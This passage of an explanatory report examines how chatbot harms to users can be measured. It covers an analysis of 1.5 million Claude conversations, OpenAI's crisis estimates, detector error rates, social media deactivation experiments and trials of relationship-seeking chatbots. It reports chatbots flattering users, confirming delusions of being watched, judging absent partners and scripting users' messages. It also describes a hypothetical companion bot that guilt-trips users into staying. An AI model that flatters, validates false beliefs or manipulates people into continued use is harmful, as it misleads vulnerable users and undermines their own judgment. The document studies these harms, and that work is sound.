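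They rated each risk from none to severe. For beliefs, it is mild if a chatbot leaves a wrong statistic uncorrected and severe if it confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. For actions, it is mild if a user asks "should I send this now?" and severe if they hand over decisions in many areas of life.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

The team took a random sample of about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small language model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, leaving about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these. Software grouped similar cases and summarised each group, so researchers did not have to read individual conversations. The table gives approximate rates from a summary by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked.

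| Risk of distorting the user's | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases a day involving beliefs alone. The risk was concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on health carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. The average across the whole service therefore greatly understates the risk for people who ask about relationships.

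In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were being stalked or watched, and treated technical glitches as proof. In others, it called a user's partner a narcissist based only on the user's account. Some users had it write their romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them.

Most of these users asked for what they got, and few argued. When users' beliefs were at risk, Claude mostly validated what they already thought and rarely invented false information. An auditor who checked only Claude's factual claims could therefore miss many cases.

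Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the risk had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it, often after sending a message Claude had drafted. These figures exclude anyone who regretted a message but never returned to the conversation to say so.

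### How users rated these conversations

Anthropic keeps conversations longer when a user has pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on 563,612 of these conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Overall, 79.8% had a thumbs-up.

| Conversations in which | Positivity rate |
|---|---|
| Claude's replies carried a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds | Above average |
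| The user seemed to have adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user had acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it | Below average |

This finding agrees with the laboratory experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people rated flattering advice highly. It also held across subject areas, so it isn't only a result of people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones. The middle row is the most worrying for complaint-based detection because the users whom Claude had misled were unusually satisfied.

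However, the results partly follow from how the team defined the categories. A conversation counted as a regretted action only if the user said she had acted because of Claude and wished she had not. Anyone who writes that is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The category leaves out users who followed bad advice and remained content, so the low ratings show only that people who recognise a harm may report it, not that people usually come to recognise it. Similarly, the signs of a false belief included remarks like "you've opened my eyes", which already express approval much as a thumbs-up does.

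The finding about risk alone has a milder version of this problem. The scheme treats a user's objections as a reason to rate the risk lower, and users who object probably also give worse ratings.

Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and users who rate replies may differ from those who never do. Even so, if users generally noticed and disliked these replies, the ratings should have been below average.

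A fourth category, users whose value judgments had shifted, also had low ratings. This is weak evidence because the team never found a clear example to check that part of the classifier against.

The share of positive ratings rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of rated conversations measured as having a moderate or severe risk also rose, especially after May 2025, although it stayed below 10%.

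The cause of the increase is unclear. As models improve, fewer people press thumbs-down over broken code, so personal conversations make up more of the rated sample. This cannot fully explain the increase, because the risk also rose within personal topics. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models, so the increase may be due more to changes in what people ask for than to changes in flattery.

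### Would training reduce the risk?

Since users rate these conversations more highly, a reward model trained on human preferences might favour them too. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited risky replies, generated up to 32 answers to each, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Selecting answers this way barely changed the share that were risky, so the reward model lacked the users' apparent preference for such answers but did little to correct for it.

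One of their examples shows how hard these answers are to judge. A tired user with a report due had not eaten by the afternoon and asked the chatbot to "just decide for me". One answer told the user to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The other gave much the same advice but ended by asking which option sounded more doable. The team classed the first as disempowering, and the reward model scored it higher. Many people would also prefer it, and could reasonably deny that it disempowered them.

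### How accurate the classifier was

The team compared Claude Opus 4.5's ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales with one person's, for 350 comparisons in total. The two agreed exactly in 74% of them and came within one level of each other in 96%. Coming within one level is a low bar, because on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, a classifier that always answered "mild" would do so for everything except the severe cases.

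The initial filter also discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated as moderate or severe, which would make the published rates slightly too low.

The study assessed each conversation separately, so it could not detect harm that builds up across many of them. It would probably have missed the case of the woman whose chatbot took her side against her sister. By the time a delayed harm appears, the company may also have deleted the conversations that led to it.

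OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on warning signs from earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can use in later ones. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In its own tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm, and by 52% for harm to others.

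A similar system could look for growing dependence or isolation, but it would have to store months of notes on the private lives of many people who are in no danger. Linking a person's conversations is more intrusive than scanning each one separately, and users who know about it may stop confiding in the chatbot.

### Signs in how people use a chatbot

Some warning signs are visible without reading conversations. A log of message times alone shows how long a person spends with a chatbot and whether she uses it at night. Such measures are proxy signals, which stand in for a harm that nobody can observe directly, and each also has harmless explanations.

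| Signal | What it might mean | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many hours a day | The chatbot is replacing sleep, work or friends | A programmer uses it for work |
| Use late at night | Insomnia, mania or distress | The user works night shifts |
| Long tenure (time since first use) | Dependence has built up | The product is useful |
| Coming back soon after saying goodbye | The user finds it hard to stop | She remembered another question |
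| Distress at message limits | She cannot cope without it | She has a deadline tonight |
| A narrowing range of topics | An obsession or a delusion | She is writing a thesis |

Several of these signs appear in known cases. The 13-year-old girl with delusions had been staying up five hours a night with her chatbot. Among the users whom Sharma and colleagues rated as dependent on Claude, some asked its permission before eating or taking medicine, often at unusual hours. Others worried about message limits, or promised to stop asking the same question and then asked it again. These cases show that the signs are common among people in trouble, but they can't be used to estimate how many users with the signs are in trouble.

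Daily hours of use, the most obvious signal, may not be the best one. In a trial described later, how long people had been users predicted how much they benefited from stopping, while daily hours did not.

Staying after saying goodbye is especially hard to interpret, because the chatbot may have caused it. A user might say goodnight to a companion chatbot, be told how lonely it will be, and stay for another twenty minutes. The company's records would show a longer session, which many companies would count as a sign that she likes the product, but it could also be evidence that the message kept her there when she wanted to go to bed.

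A company whose chatbot guilt-trips users when they try to leave could test the effect by giving a random half of them a plain goodbye instead. If that half left sooner, the guilt trip must have been keeping the others in the conversation, whether or not anyone had noticed or complained. However, a company that ran this test to increase use would adopt the guilt trip because of the same result.

### OpenAI's study of heavy users

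*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, examined both conversations and patterns of use. It focused on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud through Advanced Voice Mode. The study compared a random sample of voice users with a heavy-use group, which included anyone who was among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on a given day.

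The team wrote 25 automatic classifiers for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name, and applied them to over 3 million conversations. Heavy users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group, in some cases more than twice as often.

Even so, most heavy users were not emotionally involved with ChatGPT. Among about 6,000 who spoke mainly English, most triggered the typical classifier for emotional cues in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth showed these cues regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. A company that treated all heavy users as emotionally dependent would be wrong about most of them. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) warns that effects on a small group of users may not show up in averages, so a company that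 looked only at averages could overlook the users who are dependent.

Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users over about three months. Most changed little, but a small number showed more emotional cues over time, and others showed fewer. The reasons were not clear from the records, because a person's conversations may become more emotional in response to ChatGPT or to something else in their life, such as a divorce.

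### Estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of serious trouble in their conversations, including several in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column applies these estimates to 800 million weekly users, the figure Sharma and colleagues cite for that month.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
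|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people are counted in more than one row, so the rows cannot be added together. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, but neither it nor the May 2026 account of safety summaries gives new estimates of how many are in crisis.

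These estimates include people who would not have complained, which is a large advantage over waiting for reports. But they measure distress, which ChatGPT may have played no part in causing. Some of these users would have been suicidal without a chatbot, and some may have been safer because they had one to talk to. Like California's referral counts, the estimates also leave out people who do not put their distress into words.

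OpenAI also estimated that updates to its model had cut unsatisfactory answers in these areas by 65% to 80%. The company judged the answers against its own guidelines, so the improvement does not show how many users were better off.

OpenAI's percentages are not comparable with those for Claude, because OpenAI counted users and Sharma and colleagues counted conversations. If 1 in 1,300 conversations carried a severe risk and each person had ten conversations a week, about 1 person in 130 would have at least one risky conversation that week, assuming the risky ones were spread at random. If the same few people had all of them, far fewer people would be affected.

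### Why most flags would be wrong

Any detector of a rare problem makes mistakes, and these can easily outnumber the affected people it correctly flags. Its accuracy has two measures, sensitivity (the share of affected people it flags) and specificity (the share of unaffected people it does not flag).

Suppose that a chatbot is making 1 user in 1,000 seriously ill, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Among a million users:

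correct flags: 1,000 affected × 90% = 900

false flags: 999,000 unaffected × 1% = 9,990

share of flags that are correct: 900 / (900 + 9,990) = 8.3%

About eleven out of twelve flags are wrong, although the detector sounds accurate. The next table shows what would help.

| Change | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3% |
| Raise sensitivity to 100% | 9.1% |
| Raise specificity to 99.9% | 47% |
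| Search a group in which 1 person in 100 is affected | 48% |

Detecting every affected person barely improves accuracy, because nearly all the errors are false alarms about the much larger number of people who are well. Reducing false alarms helps far more, as does searching where the problem is more common, such as in conversations about relationships.

Checking each flag with a second, equally accurate detector also helps. It would confirm 810 of the 900 correct flags but only about 100 of the 9,990 false ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. This works only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Detectors based on hours of use and night-time use would not qualify, because someone who works through the night with a chatbot would trigger both.

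Human reviewers could provide the second check, but there may be too few of them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that is responsible for searching millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. A correct flag also does not help if it leads to no action. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of such a failure.

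How many false flags are acceptable depends on how the company responds to a flag. Showing a helpline number to eleven people who do not need it may be acceptable if it also reaches one who does, but calling the police to all twelve homes would be harder to justify.

### What an imperfect detector can still measure

False flags also distort estimates of how common a problem is. In the example, the detector flags about 1.09% of users, eleven times the true rate. A company that knows the detector's specificity can subtract the expected false flags, but a tiny error in the specificity makes the corrected estimate very inaccurate. The same number of flags would imply about 440 affected users per million if the specificity were 98.95% rather than 99%, and about 1,560 if it were 99.05%.

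False positives could inflate the published rates for Claude. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. If the classifier wrongly gave that rating to just 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, or 0.05%, about two thirds of the cases rated severe would be false. The initial filter makes such errors less likely, but a check on 50 conversations could not rule them out. OpenAI acknowledges the same problem in its own estimates and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

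Comparisons between groups of users are more reliable than totals. If a company randomly assigns each user one of two chatbot versions and applies the same detector to both groups, false flags should be about equally common in each. A difference in flags then points to a real difference between the versions, unless the new version's style itself causes more false flags. Phang and colleagues note that a chatbot with a more engaging personality may express affection more often, and so trigger their classifiers, whatever the user does.

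### Checking a signal against an independent outcome

These calculations all require first measuring the detector's accuracy. Suppose a company wants to treat night-time use as a sign of worsening mental health. It would record the night-time use of a random sample of users, including light users, and some months later have clinicians who have not seen the logs interview them. Comparing the logs with the clinicians' findings would give the detector's sensitivity and specificity. The company would then have to repeat the test on new people, because a cut-off chosen to suit one group usually works less well on another. It would also have to retest whenever the product changed substantially.

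Phang and colleagues carried out a limited version of such a check by comparing their classifiers' results with survey answers from about 400 people who held most of their conversations in English. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend more often expressed affection for it, sought its support and treated it as human. The classifiers were therefore detecting something that users recognised. But the respondents had volunteered, and regarding a chatbot as a friend is not in itself a harm.

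Surveys are also a poor way to check a detector's accuracy for users who can no longer recognize that they are being harmed. If a detector flags such a user and she answers that she has never felt better, the flag will count as a mistake, and the company may adjust the detector to ignore people like her. A fair test needs independent evidence, such as a clinical assessment, a hospital record, a relative's account or an exam taken without AI.

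### Cause, symptom or neither

A signal can predict harm without causing it. Heavy chatbot use is a cause if it replaces sleep or time with friends, and a symptom if loneliness or mania came first and led the person to the chatbot. Something else can also cause both the heavy use and the harm. For example, someone who loses her job has more time for a chatbot and fewer colleagues to talk to, so she would see less of other people even if she never used it.

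Data from a four-week trial that ran alongside OpenAI's analysis show how hard these are to separate. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day but could use it for longer. Phang and colleagues compared their time on it with their answers to questions about contact with friends and family. They report three correlations, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

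- People with less social contact at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (−0.09).
- People who used it more lost more social contact during the trial (−0.22).
- People with less social contact at the start tended to gain some (−0.07).

The first result suggests that heavy use is a symptom, and the second that it is a cause. The third seems to contradict them, since the people most inclined to use ChatGPT heavily were the most likely to gain social contact. Phang and colleagues suggest regression to the mean as a possible explanation. Some people with very low scores at the start were having an unusually bad week, and would probably have scored higher a month later whatever they did.

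Participants who used ChatGPT for longer still tended to have less social contact at the end of the trial after the researchers adjusted for how much they had at the start. This suggests that heavy use was not only a symptom of earlier isolation. But participants chose how long to use ChatGPT rather than being randomly assigned, so an event during the trial, such as losing a job, could have both increased their use and reduced their social contact.

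Even the strongest of the three correlations is too weak to identify individuals. If use and loss of social contact both followed bell curves, a correlation of this size would mean that about 18% of the heaviest tenth of users were also among the tenth who lost the most contact, compared with 10% of people chosen at random.

How a company should respond to heavy use depends on whether the use is causing harm or is a symptom of another problem. If it is a symptom, it can help the company find people who need support, but a daily limit would not treat the underlying problem and might take away something that was helping. A limit makes sense only if the use itself is causing harm, and testing that requires changing how much people use a chatbot and measuring the effects.

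## Social media deactivation experiments as a precedent

Economists have already run tests of this kind on social media, which posed the same problem before chatbots did. Billions of people choose to use Facebook, Instagram or TikTok, and economists usually treat such a choice as evidence that a product benefits its users. Critics blame these apps for a decline in young people's mental health. Users can hardly settle the dispute from their own experience, because they don't know how they would have felt without the apps.

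Hundreds of studies have compared people who use social media a lot with people who use it less. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) checked such comparisons against a randomised experiment on the same users. Comparing different people, or following the same people over time, gave estimates that were wrong in unpredictable directions. Some had the wrong sign, making a harmful effect look beneficial or the reverse.

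The more reliable method is a deactivation experiment, in which researchers pay a random selection of existing users to stop.

### How the experiments work

A full version has six steps:

1. Researchers ask each user for the smallest payment she would accept to leave the platform for, say, four weeks.
2. They divide the willing users at random into a group that leaves and a group that stays.
3. They promise the first group money for staying away.
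4. They check that its members really do stay away.
5. At the end, they ask both groups the same questions about mood, habits and knowledge.
6. They ask for everyone's price again.

The price in step 1 measures how much the user thinks the platform is worth to her, and step 5 measures how she does without it. If she demands $100 to leave and then feels better because she left, her choice was a poor guide to her wellbeing.

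Users might exaggerate their price to get a better deal, so researchers often make the payment depend on a random offer, which makes it best for users to state their true price. If the offer is at least as high as the user's stated price, she leaves and receives the offer. Otherwise, she stays and is not paid. Suppose her true price is $40. If she says $60 and the offer is $50, she misses a deal that would have left her $10 better off. If she says $20 and the offer is $30, she has to leave for $10 less than her true price.

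### Four weeks without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) ran a Facebook deactivation experiment in the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They randomised 2,897 people. Their main analysis covered those who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would accept $102 to leave it for a month.

People who deactivated their accounts spent less time online and more time with friends and family, though also more time watching television alone. They reported higher wellbeing and held less polarised political views, but they knew less about the news.

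After the payments stopped, these people continued to use Facebook much less than the comparison group. They also asked for less money to leave it again. Allcott and colleagues concluded that the usual measures, which rely on what people would pay to keep Facebook or accept to give it up, may overstate how much it benefits its users.

The lower price may mean that some people found life without Facebook better than they expected. But it would also fit an addictive product, which people want more the more they have used it, so others may have just lost a habit. In that case, the experiment changed what they wanted, and it is unclear which price to trust, just as it was unclear which version of Bob to ask about his conspiracy theories.

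*The Production and Consumption of Social Media* (2021) offers another reason people might keep using something that makes them less happy. Users enjoy getting attention, and they get it partly by giving attention to other people's posts, which they may not enjoy.

### The experiment before the 2020 election

The 2025 paper reports a much larger experiment that Meta researchers and independent academics ran together before the 2020 presidential election. It covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, who each spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. About a quarter, chosen at random, could earn $150 by staying off the platform for six weeks. The others could earn $25 by staying off it for only the first week.

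The comparison group also took a week off, so everyone knew they were in a study about leaving social media. This made it less likely that the two groups would answer differently just because one had guessed what the researchers hoped to find. It also means the results measure the effect of five extra weeks away.

Meta's own records showed who logged in. On a typical day in those five weeks, 15% to 20% of the people paid to stay away used the platform anyway, compared with about 90% of the others. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the difference between the groups by the reduction in use, which for Facebook was about 87%:

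effect of stopping = difference between the groups / 0.87

In the survey, people reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The table shows how much these answers improved, in standard deviations, and how people spent their time.

| | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Depression | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Anxiety | 0.028 | 0.024 |
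| All three combined | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Time on the platform's app | −37 minutes a day | −20 minutes a day |
| Time on all phone apps | −9 minutes a day | No clear change |

The combined Facebook effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The average improvement across both platforms and all three questions was equivalent to about 4 in every 100 people answering "often" instead of "sometimes" when asked how much of the time they felt happy.

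The last two rows show that people who deactivated Facebook spent about three quarters of the time they saved in other apps, and people who deactivated Instagram spent all of it in other apps. The experiment therefore mostly measured the effect of replacing one app with others. Participants in the 2018 experiment reported a larger shift to offline activities, but that study relied on self-reports, whereas this one tracked some participants' phones.

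The effects on some users may be larger than the averages. Leaving Instagram improved the combined score by 0.111 SD among women aged 18 to 24, while no other group of Instagram users showed a clear effect. People over 35 seemed to benefit most from leaving Facebook. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main results because the researchers had not planned them in advance. Heavy users did not benefit significantly more than lighter ones on either platform, which is another reason to be careful about using hours of use as a proxy for harm.

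### Colleges that got Facebook at different times

Paying individuals to leave a platform cannot show what happens when a whole community joins. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin studied this using Facebook's staggered rollout. The site started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to successive groups of American colleges before admitting the general public in September 2006, so students at some colleges had access while students at others did not.

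The researchers combined the arrival dates for 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of student health. They compared how much mental health changed at colleges that had just received Facebook with how much it changed elsewhere over the same period:

effect = change at colleges that got Facebook − change at colleges still waiting

Suppose scores for poor mental health rose by 0.10 SD at one college after Facebook arrived, and by 0.02 SD at another that did not have it yet. The estimated effect would be 0.08 SD. The subtraction removes permanent differences between the colleges, such as how demanding they are, and the effects of events that affected all students alike, such as a recession. The estimate is right only if scores at the two colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. As a check, Braghieri and colleagues also compared students at the same college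 who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time.

They found that Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 SD, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. On a standard depression questionnaire, this equals a rise from 25% to 27% in the share of students with depression. At a college of 10,000 students, that would be 200 more students with depression, on top of the 2,500 who already had it.

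The effect was stronger for students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook also changed how much students thought their classmates drank. Both results suggest that students felt worse because they compared their own social lives with what they saw online. Diagnoses of depression and use of antidepressants also rose among the students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them most at risk of mental illness.

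Students in the study answered questions about their health, and the researchers later used Facebook's arrival dates to link those answers to Facebook. The students therefore did not have to suspect that Facebook was affecting them, and they had little opportunity to adjust their answers to suit the researchers.

*thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a commentary on a statistics blog, describes the study as one of the few in this field whose design may support causal conclusions. But Facebook in 2004 had no news feed and far fewer users, so its effects may differ from those of later versions. The results also cover only college students.

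### Paying for everyone to leave

A person can be worse off because a product exists and still be right to use it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested whether this is true of TikTok and Instagram by asking more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on three situations. In the first, the student would leave the platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. In the second, the other participating students at her university would also be offered money to leave. In the third, all the participating students would leave together, and she could either ask for money in return or give up money to make it happen.

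| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users wanted if others were also offered money | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Share of non-users who would pay for this | 83% | 56% |

The last row comes from *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later summary of the research. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, and 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram gave it as their main reason.

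The prices show why individual choices cannot reveal this harm. Take a campus without TikTok as the starting point and give it a value of zero:

everyone uses TikTok, including her: −$24

everyone uses TikTok except her: −$24 − $55 = −$79

The average user keeps TikTok because staying is worth −$24 to her and leaving alone is worth −$79. She would most like nobody to use it, an outcome worth $0 to her, but she cannot bring that about by herself. Her daily use, her refusal to delete the app and the $55 she demands for leaving all make TikTok look valuable to her. Even a deactivation experiment would miss the harm, because it removes a few people from the platform while their friends remain.

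When the researchers asked the same questions about map apps, users on average wanted to be paid to accept everyone losing the apps, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them. The students' answers about social media therefore did not just reflect a general dislike of technology.

The exact dollar values are less certain. The researchers had promised to carry out the joint deactivation only if they could recruit two thirds of the students at a university, and participants thought this had about a 45% chance of happening. Roughly half of those who started the survey declined to join the deactivation study. For TikTok, 60% of users would pay for everyone to leave for four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without the app, possibly because some wanted everyone to take a break from it but didn't want it to disappear. Among Instagram users, a large minority would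 pay for everyone to leave.

### The dispute over effect sizes

Marginal Revolution's *Is this a lot or a little?* (2025) is a blog post about the 2020 election experiment, in which leaving Facebook improved wellbeing by an estimated 0.06 SD. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 SD, so leaving Facebook was about 22% as effective and leaving Instagram about 15%. The Facebook effect was a little over a third of the difference in mood between participants earning $50,000 to $100,000 and those earning less. Even an effect this small could matter across hundreds of millions of users, if it is real.

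Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, questioned the finding that leaving Instagram improved users' mood, because the result is not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The experiment had 61 main outcomes, most of them political. Even if leaving had no effect on any of them, about three would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold (61 × 0.05). The Facebook result easily passes the threshold after the correction. The uncorrected figure is more relevant to someone who was interested only in mood from the start, but the evidence is clearly weaker for Instagram than for Facebook.

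In a 2024 meta-analysis, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled the results of 27 experiments on social media and mental health, and found an average effect that he could not distinguish from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who consider social media a major cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health, replied that he had mixed breaks of a few days or less with breaks of several weeks. People who have just given up a habit may feel worse at first, so the short breaks could cancel out the benefits of the longer ones in the average.

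The choice of studies matters. Allcott and colleagues counted only experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. They found seven before their own, with an average benefit of 0.11 SD, and left out 26 related experiments that did not meet their criteria. The seven results ranged from 0.02 SD in a study of 151 people to 0.47 SD in a study of 140. Their confidence intervals were on average 0.28 SD wide, or about 0.14 SD on either side of the estimate. An experiment that imprecise would usually fail to detect a true effect of 0.06 SD, so one would expect a collection of small studies to show no clear result whether the effect was small or absent.

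Participants may also have guessed the aim, since they knew they had given up Facebook for a study and many had probably read that social media is bad for them. Having the comparison group take a week off reduces this problem but does not remove it, as the study's designers acknowledge. The people who stayed away for six weeks also earned $125 more than the others, which may have improved some people's mood. The college study largely avoids both objections, because its participants were not paid to leave Facebook and answered a general health survey. It found a somewhat larger effect, which makes it harder to attribute the experimental results only to payment and to participants guessing the aim.

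Other factors limit how widely the results apply. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the 2020 experiment, which excluded anyone who would not leave for $25 a week. The excluded users may be those who benefit most from the platform or those most dependent on it. Five weeks is also short compared with the years people spend on social media. At the colleges, the harm grew with longer exposure, at least over the first two and a half years.

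### What Meta found and did not publish

Meta also ran its own deactivation study, Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020, according to a court filing by American school districts that are suing the company. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. The filing, which became public in November 2025, alleges that Meta ended the project without publishing the findings, although some of its own researchers considered them valid. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed.

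Critics of the published experiments have pointed out the weaknesses of a week-long study in which people know that they have given up Facebook. These weaknesses are reasons to run a better study, and Meta was able to take part in one, the election experiment that began the same year. Under its terms, the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. The results on mood still did not appear until April 2025, more than four years after the experiment ended.

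Tracking outcomes does not protect anyone if only the company's employees see the results. The same risk applies to chatbot companies, which are in the best position to run deactivation experiments because they can see which participants have actually stopped using the chatbot.

### What carries over to chatbots

The basic design transfers easily to chatbots, and *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) has already used it. But several features of chatbots would change what the results mean.

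Social media is worth more to a person when her friends use it, which is part of why it is so hard to quit on her own. Most people use a chatbot in private, and it works equally well whether or not their friends have one. A person who wants to stop can therefore usually do so without being left out, so her choice is somewhat better evidence of what she wants. But chatbots could still create traps of a different kind. A student may use one for essays only because she expects her classmates to, and would prefer that nobody did. If Ruth's friends all began spending their evenings with companion chatbots, she would see less of them even if she had never used one. Paying Ruth to give up her chatbot would not bring her friends back, so an experiment on individuals would miss this harm too. Researchers could detect it by asking people for the same three prices that Bursztyn and colleagues did.

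Chatbots are also more useful for practical work than social media is. Someone who gives up Instagram for a month loses entertainment and contact with friends, while a programmer who gives up a chatbot may miss a deadline. This makes it harder to interpret why someone demands a high payment to give up a chatbot. The amount could reflect dependence or just the value of the work, as it presumably does for map apps. An experiment could separate the two by letting people keep a chatbot for work and paying them to give it up for personal advice and company. Practical usefulness also affects who takes part, since people who rely most on a chatbot at work may refuse any payment the researchers can afford.

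Checking that people had stopped using chatbots would also be harder. Meta could see every login to Facebook, but chatbots are built into search engines, phones and office software, and no single company can see all their use. As with Instagram, people might replace one product with another. If they switched from ChatGPT to Claude, the experiment would measure the difference between two chatbots and reveal little about life without one.

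The surveys would also need to change. Questions about happiness, depression and anxiety suit a product that people suspect of making them miserable, but they would not detect a false belief that someone is pleased to hold, or a lawyer's declining ability to write an argument. Researchers would need tests of knowledge and skill, and perhaps accounts from friends and relatives.

Finally, a deactivation experiment can detect only harms that begin to reverse while people are away. A low mood may lift within five weeks. A friendship that ended because a chatbot encouraged a quarrel probably won't recover in that time, and a skill that faded over three years may need months of practice to return. In both cases, people who stopped using AI would look much like those who continued, so the experiment would miss the harm.

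## Trials that assign people to use or give up chatbots

In some experiments, researchers ask people to talk to a chatbot for several weeks, and in others they pay regular users to stop. Assigning use also lets researchers compare versions of a chatbot, such as a warm one and a formal one.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (feeling drawn back to it). The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep returning to a slot machine that is no longer fun. A thumbs-up mainly records liking, so a company that relies on ratings could miss users who want to use a chatbot more and more but enjoy it less.

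Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this separation in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot ran on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, and the researchers made five versions by adjusting the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken its tendency to seek a relationship with the user. The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed to have feelings and took a personal interest in the user, while the most relationship-avoiding version was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one version and to either personal or political topics.

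After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. From then on, ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation, and ratings of the others rose by 0.19:

lead after 20 conversations = 11 − 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 4 points

Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. This distress was 6 points higher on average with the relationship-seeking versions. It grew in every group over the month, and faster with those versions. People who had used them were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

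A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a survey about a month later. In this group, the relationship-seeking versions had no clear effect on plans for future companionship, which suggests that the effect requires repeated conversations. But the study did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or twenty, so this comparison is weaker than the comparisons between versions.

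The evidence on wanting has some weaknesses. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, and some sadness at a farewell is normal. Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Part of that figure must be noise, because each person rated their sadness only four times and random ups and downs can produce a trend. The comparison between randomised groups is more reliable. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the relationship-seeking version was combined with personal topics.

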